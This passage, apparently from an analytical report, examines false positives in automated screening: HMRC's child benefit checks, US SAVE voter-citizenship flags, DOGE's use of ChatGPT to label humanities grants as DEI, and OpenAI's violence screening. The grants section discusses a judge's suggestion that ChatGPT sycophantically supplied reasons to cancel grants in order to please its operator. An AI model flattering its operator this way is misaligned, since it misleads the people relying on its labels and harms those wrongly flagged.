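The true false-positive rate was probably higher than 0.2%, because that figure divides the errors by all 6.9 million families, and HMRC doesn't appear to have screened them all. In the pilot, 1,938 of 200,000 families were wrongly matched, or about 1%. In the rollout, the Home Office returned 40,537 matches. HMRC said the match rate was about the same as in the pilot, which implies that about 1.9 million records were checked. HMRC investigated about 62% of the usable matches before it stopped, which is equivalent to screening about 1.2 million families, so its 14,156 wrong matches imply a false-positive rate of about 1.2%.

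Correct matches made up just over 1% of the pilot's sample and wrong matches slightly less, so precision was 54%. Nobody investigated the 195,738 claimants who produced no match, so the number of emigrants the system missed is unknown.

Before the launch, HMRC estimated that the eligible claimants affected by the scheme would make up less than 1% of all recipients and would face a "small additional administrational burden". One per cent of 6.9 million is 69,000 families. At the pilot's rates, checking every recipient would have found about 77,000 ineligible claims and led to enquiries into about 49,000 eligible families, even with the payroll check in place.

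The errors affected Northern Ireland most. Someone who flies out of Belfast, returns through Dublin and drives home across the open land border leaves no record of coming back. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the rollout had included 826 people in Northern Ireland, of whom 744 were eligible (Marks, 2026). Precision there was about 10%, a quarter of the scheme's overall figure.

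### Stopping the money first

Families wrongly flagged in the child benefit scheme lost their payments until someone accepted their evidence. HMRC took the pilot's success rate as support for suspending payments immediately, although about two in five of the families it suspended in the pilot were eligible.

The financial case for stopping payments first was weak. At 2026–27 rates, child benefit is £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further one. Paying the roughly 9,300 ineligible claimants for another month would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. Even if HMRC had failed to recover that money, the loss would have been small beside the £60 million it expected the rollout to save. At the start, the suspensions took payments away from about three eligible families for every two ineligible ones.

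Eligible families had a month to gather return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a medical summary. Some told journalists it was stressful to lose income suddenly and have to hand over intimate records. HMRC had handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout by February 2026.

These complaints arrived too late to prevent most of the damage. HMRC opened only a few hundred enquiries a week until mid-September, then increased the number quickly, and realised around mid-October that something was wrong. In the two weeks from 13 October it opened about 9,800 more, the busiest fortnight of the rollout. People need time to open a letter, look for documents and ring a helpline, so a system that can flag thousands of people a week will have flagged many of them before the first errors come to light. An AI agent could work much faster than HMRC's temporary staff.

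HMRC acted within two to four weeks of recognising the problem. It stopped opening enquiries and trained the new staff to do a simplified payroll check. By mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments automatically. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and offered compensation to those who could show financial loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, an average of about £63. HMRC cites the low compensation and small number of complaints as a sign that the harm was limited. Michigan's experience with appeals is a reason to be cautious about that argument, since people who get their money back may not bother to complain.

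### Why the counts disagree

Estimates of how many families HMRC wrongly suspended depend heavily on the date. Marks gave the committee month-by-month totals:

| | Cases closed | Confirmed eligible | Share ineligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 2,500 | 19% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 12,800 | 8% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 13,700 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 14,400 | 39% |

From the December totals, more than nine in ten suspensions appeared to be mistakes. By February the figure had fallen to six in ten because most of the ineligible cases closed in January and February, not because HMRC had changed its mind about thousands of families. Eligible people had replied quickly to get their money back, and the payroll check had cleared many others in bulk. Some of the ineligible cases that closed later probably involved people who never replied.

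Official figures differ too. HMRC reported about 9,500 ineligible claimants in April, but the National Audit Office counted 9,010 because it treated 507 cases as open after the claimants had asked for a review. The pilot's success rate is 54% when calculated from all matches, including the people whom the payroll check removed, and this measures the travel data alone. The rate is 61% when calculated from enquiries, which measures the travel data and the payroll check together.

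### The case for the scheme, and its redesign

HMRC estimates that it lost £270 million to child benefit fraud and error in 2024–25, about 2% of what it paid out, and unreported moves abroad are one of the main causes. The rollout found more than 9,000 people who were receiving money they weren't entitled to. The estimated saving of £60 million is about £6,500 per person, more than four years of payments for one child, so it presumably includes payments HMRC would otherwise have kept making for years.

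HMRC's best argument is that without some way of picking out likely cases, it would have to ask all 6.9 million families to prove periodically that they still live in Britain, which would inconvenience far more people than the travel data did. The National Audit Office agreed that the data were useful and said HMRC "should not be deterred" from trying new methods. It criticised the changes made between the pilot and the rollout, and the managers who allowed them without scrutiny.

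When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it put the payroll check back at the beginning. It added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, excluded people in Northern Ireland who had travelled to the Irish Republic, and removed claims for children born after the absence. Claimants now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. They need two kinds of evidence instead of four, and HMRC sends the long form as a follow-up only to those who may qualify under the withdrawal agreement. HMRC began with 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked every case.

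By 27 July it had opened almost 4,100 enquiries under the new rules and closed about 650. Nearly half of the closed cases involved an ineligible claimant. That share could rise, since eligible claimants were the first to reply last time, but the more careful match still picks out roughly as many eligible people as ineligible ones. The main improvement for eligible families is that their payments continue while they answer the letter.

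The savings will probably be smaller than the £366 million over five years that HMRC originally forecast. Marks now expects less than the government's published estimate of £350 million. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is again considering a longer look-back period, this time with safeguards for people whose absence came before their claim.

### The model on trial at the Department for Work and Pensions

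In November 2026 another British department, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), was testing a machine-learning system for similar work. The DWP runs Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the model helps choose which claims go through a Targeted Case Review, and staff make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

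These reviews check for any incorrect payment. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claimant selected for one may be receiving too much or too little, or may be committing fraud. Mistakes of all kinds are more common than fraud alone, so the model has an easier task than MiDAS did. The trial also changes the department's approach. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* (2024) records a minister telling Parliament in December 2024 that the department did not use algorithmic risk scores to select cases for these reviews.

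The department has given little information about errors. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the results differed between groups such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. The department replied in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) that it doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave no outcome rates. The answer is compatible with the trial, because choosing a claim for review is a different step from referring it to fraud investigators, though the distinction may matter little to a claimant whose review goes badly.

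The department has published a little more about an older model, which looks for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit. According to Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits*, the model performs about three times better than a control group at identifying high-risk requests. Presumably this means the requests it flags are three times as likely to be improper as those in the control group. If so, the share of its flags that are correct depends on how common improper requests are. That share would be 15% if 5% of all requests were improper, and 60% if 20% were.

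DWP told MPs that the older model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. Calculating the model's precision would also require knowing how many flagged requests staff approved and whether those they rejected were fraudulent.

The department's main safeguard for the new model is that staff will make the decisions. The protection this gives depends on what they check before deciding. HMRC also told the National Audit Office that its staff, not a computer, had decided to suspend each family's payments, but in the first rollout they did so without checking whether the parent still had a job in Britain.

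## Citizenship checks on American voter rolls

Like HMRC, American election officials have had to choose between checking existing government records on a flagged person and making that person prove their case first. Only citizens may vote in federal elections, and since 2025 many states have searched their voter rolls for noncitizens using a federal system called SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements). SAVE matches database records, so its error rate can't be used to estimate a language model's. But an AI agent that checked citizenship in the same records would tend to misclassify the same people.

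### How SAVE came to search whole voter rolls

SAVE dates from 1987 and belongs to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security. Benefit offices used it to check whether immigrants qualified for benefits. Election officials rarely used it, for reasons given in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026). Officials had to pay for each search, look up one person at a time and supply an immigration number they seldom had. SAVE also returned nothing on citizens born in the United States, because it didn't search Social Security records.

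The Trump administration removed these obstacles in 2025. Searches became free, and states could upload thousands of records at once. USCIS (2025) presented the changes as a way to eliminate voter fraud. Officials can now search by name, date of birth and either a full Social Security number or its last four digits. By October 2026, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed up.

Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group critical of SAVE, says in *What Is the SAVE System?* that the system tries to check immigration and passport records if the first query marks someone as foreign-born. But as of December 2025, it couldn't search the immigration files without an immigration number, which the Social Security Administration often doesn't have, so many results came from Social Security data alone.

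Those data are often out of date for immigrants who have become citizens. Many get a Social Security number years before they naturalise, and the record may list them as noncitizens until someone updates it. People who became citizens as children, when their parents naturalised, are especially hard for SAVE to identify as citizens because they may never have applied for their own certificate of citizenship.

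Anthony Nel moved from South Africa to Texas at age eight and became a citizen as a teenager. He had been voting for almost ten years when his county wrote to ask for proof of citizenship. He had a US passport, which he showed to an NPR reporter for the article *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters*.

USCIS acknowledges in a fact sheet that SAVE may be unable to confirm the citizenship of people like Nel. SAVE has a multi-step review for unclear cases, but according to a privacy assessment the department published in October 2025, the second and third steps aren't available for searches by Social Security number. States use those searches to check voter rolls.

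### The 2,724 flagged voters in Texas

In October 2025, Texas announced that it had run its entire roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE. The state flagged 2,724 people as "potential noncitizens", about one in 6,600, and sent their names to 177 counties to investigate. Most of the counties that the state's association of election officials had heard from relied on letters to the voters. A voter who didn't prove their citizenship within 30 days lost their registration, but could get it back immediately by showing proof later, even at a polling place.

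Denton County, north of Dallas, sent notices to 84 people. By December the outcomes, as reported by NPR, were:

| Outcome in Denton County | Voters |
|---|---|
| Proved they were citizens | 14 |
| Had stated on their forms that they weren't citizens, but were registered in error | 14 |
| Lost their registration without proof either way | 56 |

The first group makes up 17% of the 84. At least that share of the flags were wrong, since any citizens who never replied are counted in the last group. Nel is also in the last group, because the county cancelled his registration before he had taken his passport to its office. Counting him, at least 15 flags were wrong. SAVE's precision in Denton was between 17%, if everyone else in the last group was a citizen, and 82%, if none of them were.

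Failing to reply is weak evidence, as it was with Michigan's fraud questionnaires, so it can't narrow that range much. Citizens and noncitizens both have reasons not to respond. Five of the 56 notices came back undeliverable. A survey found that 7% of adult citizens in Texas, and 12% of those under 30, lack easy access to documents proving their citizenship. The Texas Tribune reported that at least one county official thought arrests of US citizens by immigration officers might have discouraged people from answering. More than half of the flagged voters in the state also appeared to be inactive and to have never voted, so they had little reason to keep a registration they didn't use.

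Texas had made this mistake before, when it announced that it had removed 6,500 noncitizens from its voter rolls. The Texas Tribune found that the total included people who had simply not answered a notice.

### A check the state could have done first

The Texas Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, keeps copies of the passports, birth certificates and immigration papers that applicants show. Some people also register to vote there, and The Texas Tribune found that at least 193 of 565 flagged voters in seven counties had done so. A department official had told legislators that its software offers registration only to citizens.

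The state confirmed to The Texas Tribune (2025) that it had sent out its list without comparing it with these records. It asked the department for the comparison on 4 May 2026, more than six months after the list went out, and the department finished on 16 June. State officials then told counties to reinstate the citizens the department had identified, according to The Texas Tribune.

By September the state had confirmed that 578 of the 2,724 flagged voters (21%) were citizens. It had also referred 117 cases of possible noncitizen voting to the attorney general (Contreras, 2026, *Texas officials announce charges, investigations related to noncitizen voting*). SAVE's precision in Texas was therefore at most 79%. The lower limit is much less certain. In the early weeks, counties identified 94 people who had stated on their forms that they weren't citizens and two other noncitizens. Together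 they made up about 4% of the list, and none had voted. For most of the flagged voters, no published result shows whether the flag was right.

Texas's elections director said most of the SAVE data agreed with the state's licensing records. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who showed a green card to get a licence and naturalised later can appear as a noncitizen in both databases. The secretary of state, Jane Nelson, acknowledged in a letter to USCIS that licence records sometimes give the wrong citizenship status, according to The Texas Tribune. In 2019 outdated data led the state to announce 95,000 potential noncitizens, many of whom turned out to be naturalised citizens. Licensing records are therefore poor evidence that a person is still a noncitizen, though they are useful for clearing someone who has shown a passport.

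According to Campaign Legal Center, Missouri told county officials to suspend the registrations of voters whom SAVE had flagged, although the system had made hundreds of errors. Voters flagged by mistake could therefore lose their registrations before they replied, as British parents lost their child benefit. In Texas, such voters had a month to reply before losing anything.

### What the 98% accuracy figure measures

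In spring 2026 USCIS told Congress that SAVE's accuracy had fallen from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025. The agency had also cut its accuracy target from 99% to 97%. The Washington Times (2026) reported these figures and a national total of about 60 million voter searches since April 2025. By March 2026 the department had used SAVE to flag more than 25,000 potential noncitizens, about one for every 2,400 searches.

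The 2% figure can't be the share of voters SAVE wrongly flags. That would be 1.2 million out of 60 million, and the system had flagged only about 25,000 people, rightly or wrongly.

It also doesn't mean that 98% of the flags are correct. If they were, about 500 of the 25,000 flags nationwide would be wrong, but Texas alone has confirmed 578 wrong flags.

USCIS measured how often its staff reached the right answer when they reviewed a record by hand. That rate doesn't show how many voters the automatic search flags by mistake. If searches by Social Security number do skip the later review steps, staff may never have reviewed many of the flags on voter rolls. The agency said that cases had become more complex and that it had lost experienced staff in the government's 2025 buyouts. These changes could explain worse manual reviews, but they have little to do with whether a database is up to date.

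A study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gives a better estimate. It found that SAVE had flagged 0.018% of the voters checked and that 22% of those flagged were citizens, according to *1 in 5 'potential noncitizens' flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026), published by the partisan outlet Democracy Docket. The centre said the true share was probably higher. If 22% held for all 25,000 flags, about 5,500 citizens would have been flagged, but the detailed data came from only four jurisdictions.

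Even careful reporters can confuse the two rates. Nissenbaum (2026) wrote in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* that SAVE had misidentified at least one in five American voters in those jurisdictions as noncitizens. But one in five is the share of flagged voters who were misidentified. Among all voters checked, the share was about one in 25,000 (22% of 0.018%).

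Official totals don't always distinguish flagged voters from confirmed noncitizens either. In late 2025 a senior Justice Department official announced that the searches had found "several thousand noncitizens" on the rolls. When NPR asked whether these were confirmed or only potential noncitizens, the department declined to comment. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security said there were 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of four states, ten times the number flagged nationwide by March. It hadn't disclosed its method, and election officials in those states doubted the number, according to OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026).

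### One in 31,000 voters, or one in 1,700

The 578 citizens wrongly flagged in Texas are about one in 31,000 of the state's registered voters. That average understates the risk to citizens born abroad. Almost all the errors fall on them, because a citizen born in Texas is unlikely to have a government record listing them as an immigrant.

Texas doesn't publish the number of naturalised citizens on its rolls, so any estimate of their false-positive rate must assume that number. If there are one million, and all 578 errors were among them, the rate is about 0.06%, or one in 1,700, which is 18 times the average for all voters. If there are two million, it is one in 3,500.

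Individuals also differ widely from that average. Most naturalised citizens pass because SAVE can find a correct record of their citizenship. Someone like Nel, whose citizenship doesn't appear in any record the search reaches, will probably fail every time a state repeats it.

Records can go years without being updated. Of the first four Denton voters officials confirmed as citizens, one had naturalised a month earlier and the other three between 2020 and 2023.

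### The case for the checks

Justice Department lawyers argued in court that only a small number of naturalised citizens may have inaccurate records, according to Zeale's *Court blocks federal citizenship database used to verify voter eligibility*. The Texas figures are consistent with this. But the rolls also contain few noncitizens, so a few hundred bad records are enough to make a large share of the flags wrong.

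SAVE makes few errors per person checked. USCIS also runs E-Verify, which employers use to check whether new hires may work. The government reports that E-Verify wrongly flags fewer than two applicants in 1,000. At two in 1,000, a search of the Texas voter roll would wrongly flag 36,000 people. Rosemary Jenks of the Immigration Accountability Project, who supports the checks, considers SAVE unusually good for a government programme.

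The stronger argument for SAVE is that it spares nearly everyone from having to prove their citizenship. About 99.98% of voters in the Bipartisan Policy Center's study passed without a flag. A state that demanded documents from every voter would burden millions of citizens, including many who don't have the papers to hand. The centre found SAVE valuable as a first screen but poor as the only test of citizenship. The study's lead author said officials need to vet each flag carefully using other information.

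Utah audited more than two million voter records in April 2026 and identified 27 noncitizens and another 25 likely ones, or about one in 40,000 if all 52 are counted. These registrations are unlawful, and the state might not have found them without SAVE. But if SAVE had flagged Utah voters at the same rate as in Texas, it would have flagged about 300 people, and officials would have had to examine several people for each noncitizen they found.

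Illegal votes are rarer still. Declare's *Texas, Arizona Officials Release New Findings about Noncitizen Voters* (2026) counted 125 cases that officials had found or referred for investigation among more than 20 million registered voters in Texas and Arizona's Maricopa County, or at most one known case for every 160,000 voters.

Federal investigators have had trouble turning leads into prosecutions. Fifield (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's Failed Hunt For Noncitizen Voters* that officials in Minnesota subpoenaed records on about 130 people and had referred one for prosecution by late March 2026. The others may still include noncitizens, since a noncitizen can be on the roll without having voted, and a prosecutor needs much more evidence than a database match.

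### The court rulings and the November elections

On 22 June 2026 a federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, ruled that the overhaul of SAVE was unlawful (Joffe-Block, 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters*). The League of Women Voters and the privacy group EPIC brought the case, which concerned privacy as well as voting rights. Sooknanan wrote that officials had combined private information with citizenship data "that they knew to be unreliable", according to The Texas Tribune. The ruling left the older version of SAVE in place. Soon afterwards another federal judge ordered the government to restore the new version for Florida, Ohio, Iowa and Indiana because of an earlier settlement.

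In early September an appeals court refused to suspend Sooknanan's ruling (EPIC's *Appeals court rejects Trump administration effort to reinstate SAVE voter purge database* (2026) gives the winning side's account). The government had argued that the combined data made citizenship checks faster and more reliable. It went to the Supreme Court, which on 25 September allowed the expanded searches to resume.

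The decision came less than six weeks before the midterm elections. News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that experts expected the decision to have little immediate effect, and that the administration's efforts had not produced purges large enough to affect the results. This is consistent with the small number of flags, though it does not help a citizen who was turned away.

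SAVE remained available to states after the elections. In December the Bipartisan Policy Center recommended that Congress choose a different permanent system and suggested adapting Help America Vote Verification. The Social Security Administration created that system in 2004 to check new voters' identities, and it doesn't currently check citizenship. The centre thinks an adapted version could be more accurate than SAVE. It would still depend on Social Security's citizenship records, however, and would flag many of the same naturalised citizens unless the agency updated those records.

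## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

When SAVE wrongly flags a citizen as a non-citizen, a passport can show the mistake. In March 2025 two US government employees used ChatGPT to find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), but they never defined what counted as related. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history and literature. By 3 April the government had cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million.

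ChatGPT screened grants rather than people. It answered one question about each grant and took no further steps, so it wasn't working as an agent. But because the grant holders sued, court documents show in detail how officials used a language model to sort a large set of files before acting on them. The cancellations still hurt people. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, said her $60,000 award required her to take leave from teaching. The government cancelled the rest of the award three months into her grant year.

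### One question per grant

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants made since January 2021 and rated each one's connection to DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or "not applicable". On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body set up to cut spending. Neither had experience managing grants.

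*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), by the federal judge who heard the case, gives the fullest account of what followed. Fox looked for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each one from the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no and then explain, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox didn't tell ChatGPT what DEI meant, and he testified that he didn't know how it understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

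The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, has published the exhibits. According to ACLS (2026), the full prompt also told ChatGPT not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Both phrases appear in answers that the judge quotes, so either ChatGPT sometimes ignored a simple instruction or Fox added the instruction partway through.

Fox copied the answers under the headings "Yes / No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel. If staff had already flagged a grant, he marked it as DEI without using ChatGPT.

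He submitted 1,162 descriptions, few enough for one person to read in about 39 hours at two minutes each.

### Why reports give both 91% and 97%

Some reports say ChatGPT flagged 1,057 of 1,163 grants (91%), and others give 97%. The two percentages measure different things, and neither is certain to be the share of grants to which ChatGPT answered yes.

| | Grants |
|---|---|
| Descriptions submitted to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
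| Cancelled and marked as DEI | 1,057 |
| On DOGE's lists to cancel | about 1,477 |
| Kept | about 40 |

The 97% is the share of grants that DOGE cancelled, about 1,477 out of 1,517, and Cummings (2026) uses it this way in a blog post. devtake's *A judge killed DOGE's grant purge* instead applies it to ChatGPT's answers, and gives 1,057 out of 1,163 as 97%.

The 91% figure is less reliable than it looks. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* that ChatGPT had analysed 1,163 proposals, of which 1,057 were flagged and 42 kept. That leaves 64 unaccounted for, which suggests that the numbers come from different lists. (The extra proposal is probably the spreadsheet's heading row.) McMahon's source for the 1,057 is the list of terminated grants, which would also include grants that Fox marked as DEI without asking ChatGPT.

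If ChatGPT was given only the grants rated "not applicable", it never assessed about 355 others. If all of those are among the 1,057, ChatGPT answered yes to only about 700 of the 1,162 descriptions, or 60%. Its real rate of yes answers was probably between 60% and 91%.

The DEI label made little difference to whether DOGE cancelled a grant. About 460 grants didn't have the label, and DOGE cancelled roughly 420 of them too. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, testified that the aim was "a clean slate" after the Biden administration. Rogelberg quotes an email in which McDonald told Fox that DOGE also wanted to cancel projects to help reduce the deficit. A grant that ChatGPT wrongly flagged would therefore probably have lost its funding anyway.

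### Heating, plastics and flap books

The High Point Museum in North Carolina had a $349,000 grant to replace an old heating, ventilation and air-conditioning system. ChatGPT answered yes, giving the reason that better preservation conditions fitted the goal of "providing greater access to diverse audiences". The proposal did mention keeping the collections accessible, but almost anything a museum does could be linked to DEI in this way. The museum had already started the work when the government cancelled the grant, and it recovered about 70% of the money.

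Rogelberg found 11 heating and cooling projects in the spreadsheet, and ChatGPT had flagged only two of them. The other flagged project, at the Shelburne Museum in Vermont, was flagged for addressing "environmental sustainability", which is a different subject from DEI. According to ACLS (2026), the NEH's leaders conceded that heating and cooling grants had no connection to DEI.

A second grant paid for a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building and waste rules. ChatGPT put "#DEI" at the end of its explanation, which was otherwise an accurate summary of the project with no mention of diversity, equity or inclusion.

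In the third case, the University of Minnesota had proposed a way to digitise old medical books with paper flaps so that readers could still lift the flaps on a screen. ChatGPT's explanation wrongly described this as promoting "inclusivity in digitization efforts". When lawyers showed McDonald the explanation, he agreed that it "mischaracterizes the grant".

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. AI researchers call this sycophancy. It's possible, but nobody tested it, for example by asking the same question in a neutral way. ChatGPT also answered no for nine heating projects, which is evidence against the idea that it said whatever would get a grant cancelled. The words "at all" may be enough to explain many of the odd answers, since even the faintest connection would justify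 a yes. The answers also date from spring 2025, so they are weak evidence about how newer models would respond.

The explanations were more useful than a bare score because anyone who read them could see that many made no sense. McDonald, who didn't know that ChatGPT had written them, told Fox on 1 April that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its "DEI Rationale" showed no DEI component. Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Fox said ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name a grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Neither of the two nominal human checks after ChatGPT is known to have saved a grant.

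### How much a yes could tell DOGE

In most of the earlier cases, the system flagged only a small share of the people it checked, and the flags were often wrong because real targets were even rarer. ChatGPT flagged most of the grants it checked, which is a different problem that would remain even if DEI projects were common.

Suppose a test flags a share *f* of all cases, and a share π of all cases are real targets. The correct flags can't outnumber the targets, so precision is at most π/*f*. A flag can therefore multiply the probability that a case is a target by at most 1/*f*. If ChatGPT flagged 91% of the grants, this limit is 1.1, and if it flagged 60%, the limit is about 1.7. The imaginary fraud detector at the start flagged about 1% of the population, and its flags raised the probability almost a hundredfold.

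If a fifth of the grants were DEI projects under some agreed definition, and ChatGPT caught every one, then at a flag rate of 91% only 22% of its flags would be correct, compared with 20% for grants picked at random. At a flag rate of 60%, 33% would be correct. Even if half of all the grants were DEI projects, 45% of the flags would be wrong at the 91% rate.

Second-stage checks don't help much here either. To check ChatGPT's flags properly, a reviewer would have had to read most of the grants, which is the work ChatGPT was supposed to save.

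When a test flags nearly every case, a negative result can be informative because it rules a case out. DOGE made little use of the negative results, since it also cancelled about nine in ten of the grants without a DEI label.

### No definition, so no error rate

All of these calculations assume that each grant either is or isn't a DEI project, but nobody had decided what counts as a DEI project. The president's order concerned grants that provided or advanced DEI. NEH staff had rated on a scale how far each grant promoted DEI. Fox asked whether a grant related to DEI "at all", which is a much lower bar, and allowed only a yes or no answer.

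The officials disagreed about what counted as DEI. One grant paid for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed black Americans in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT classified the film as DEI because the event had affected black civil rights. Fox testified that it was DEI because it was "focused on a singular race". McDonald testified that it wasn't, which would make the flag a false positive.

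Fox also testified that he looked for projects "inherently focused on any ethnicity, culture, gender". Taken literally, that description would cover the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York, which ChatGPT flagged for celebrating the culture of the period. McMahon cited the house as an example of how incoherent the labels were, since the Dutch settlers were hardly a marginalised group.

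In the law that created the NEH, Congress told the agency to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", which makes the literal reading even broader. If such work counts as relating to DEI, a large share of the agency's grants would qualify, and many of ChatGPT's strangest answers would be technically right. The false-positive rate could be anything from low to very high, depending on the definition. A better model couldn't settle this, because there is no ground truth to compare its answers with.

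When the question is undefined, the standard can also shift from one case to the next. ChatGPT flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans because it would recognise their contributions. It answered no for a reading programme for veterans and other residents of West Texas, explaining that the programme "focuses on veterans". A written rule might have included both projects, neither, or only the one about an ethnic minority, but Fox never had to choose, so he in effect left the choice to ChatGPT.

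Two people could have exposed the problem in a day by labelling the same 100 grants separately and comparing their answers. If they disagreed about 30 of them, no model could have agreed with both people on more than 70. Similarly, if an agent is told to find "suspicious" travellers or "extremist" posts without a definition of those terms, its operator can't say how often it is wrong, however well it performs in the kind of tests described later.

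### Who answers for ChatGPT's labels

McMahon ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations violated the First Amendment, because the government had punished grant holders for views it associated with DEI and for their perceived link to the Biden administration. McMahon also found unlawful discrimination. In hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's explanation showed that it had flagged a grant solely because the project involved a particular race, sex or other protected trait, and Fox had done nothing to prevent that. Finally, McMahon found that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel NEH grants.

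The government's lawyers tried to separate its decisions from ChatGPT's answers by saying that Fox used the tool only to bring out the context in which a grant might relate to DEI. McMahon took this to mean that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, and compared it to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. McMahon held that once the government uses such classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

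The government also argued that a court would have to check whether each grant's label was right. McMahon agreed that many labels were wrong but said it "did not matter whether the characterization was correct", because the label was enough to mark a grant for cancellation. The ruling therefore gives no error rate for ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, the government would have been just as liable if the model had identified DEI projects perfectly.

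In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026), a lawyer who writes about regulation, says the ruling's main lesson is that a language model is a tool and can't be treated as a decision-maker. Ascher argues that agencies should use these models only where accountable officials can meaningfully check the output. The ruling is narrower because it concerns constitutional claims against the government. It doesn't decide what a private company owes someone its model wrongly flags, or whether the model's developer shares the blame.

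The written explanations also helped the plaintiffs. Ascher notes that courts very rarely see such direct evidence of a discriminatory motive. But the government first produced just 27 documents, none of which mentioned AI, and handed over about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to complete the record. The cancellation letter didn't mention ChatGPT or DEI, so a grant holder who received nothing else could not have known there was a label to dispute.

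McMahon declared the cancellations void and permanently barred the government from enforcing them or cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. Her order also required the government to notify everyone affected, but not to pay the money immediately. Grant holders who want to enforce payment may have to bring a separate case in another court.

The government appealed on 6 July 2026. ACLS told grant holders that the ruling still applied during the appeal and that they had until 13 July to file the paperwork needed to get their grants back.

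## OpenAI's screening of ChatGPT users for violence

OpenAI screens ChatGPT users for signs that they are planning violence. A violent plot is easier to define than a connection to DEI, but it is hard to establish whether a user would have carried it out, especially if the police step in first. OpenAI uses language models for some of the screening, so this case is closer to an AI agent screening a whole population than face matching or tax records are. OpenAI has described the process in some detail but has released very few numbers.

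### From a chat to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a screening process that begins with automated systems scanning what users write and how they behave. These systems include classifiers, which sort text into categories; reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering; and software that looks for known harmful files. The document gives no error rate for any of them.

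Trained staff then look at each flagged account or conversation, along with the surrounding messages and the user's past behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user broke the rules, or pass the case on for closer review. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes all the user's accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal. Most enforcement, including most bans for violence, goes no further.

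OpenAI investigates a small number of cases in more detail and rates their risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

A mistake does more harm at each stage. If the software flags a novelist, a stranger at OpenAI reads the draft. If OpenAI then mistakenly bans the novelist, they lose their account, and a mistaken referral could lead to police coming to their home.

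OpenAI acknowledges that people write about violence for many reasons, such as reacting to the news, venting anger or writing fiction. Its reviewers can read more of a user's messages, but they have no check comparable to the identity document that confirms or rules out a face match in the street. The software and the reviewers judge the same text, so their errors are likely to be correlated, and a realistic enough story could mislead both.

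### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged an account whose user had written about gun violence. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the systems that caught it scan for misuse, including use that may further violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the account. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) reported that some of them recommended telling the police, but the company's leaders overruled them. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

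In February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, before killing herself.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for going to the police.

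The first two stages had therefore worked, and the false negative came at the referral stage. More sensitive software would not have helped, because OpenAI's leaders already knew about the account and decided that it did not meet their rule. They arguably applied the rule correctly, since the attack came eight months later and few people would call that imminent.

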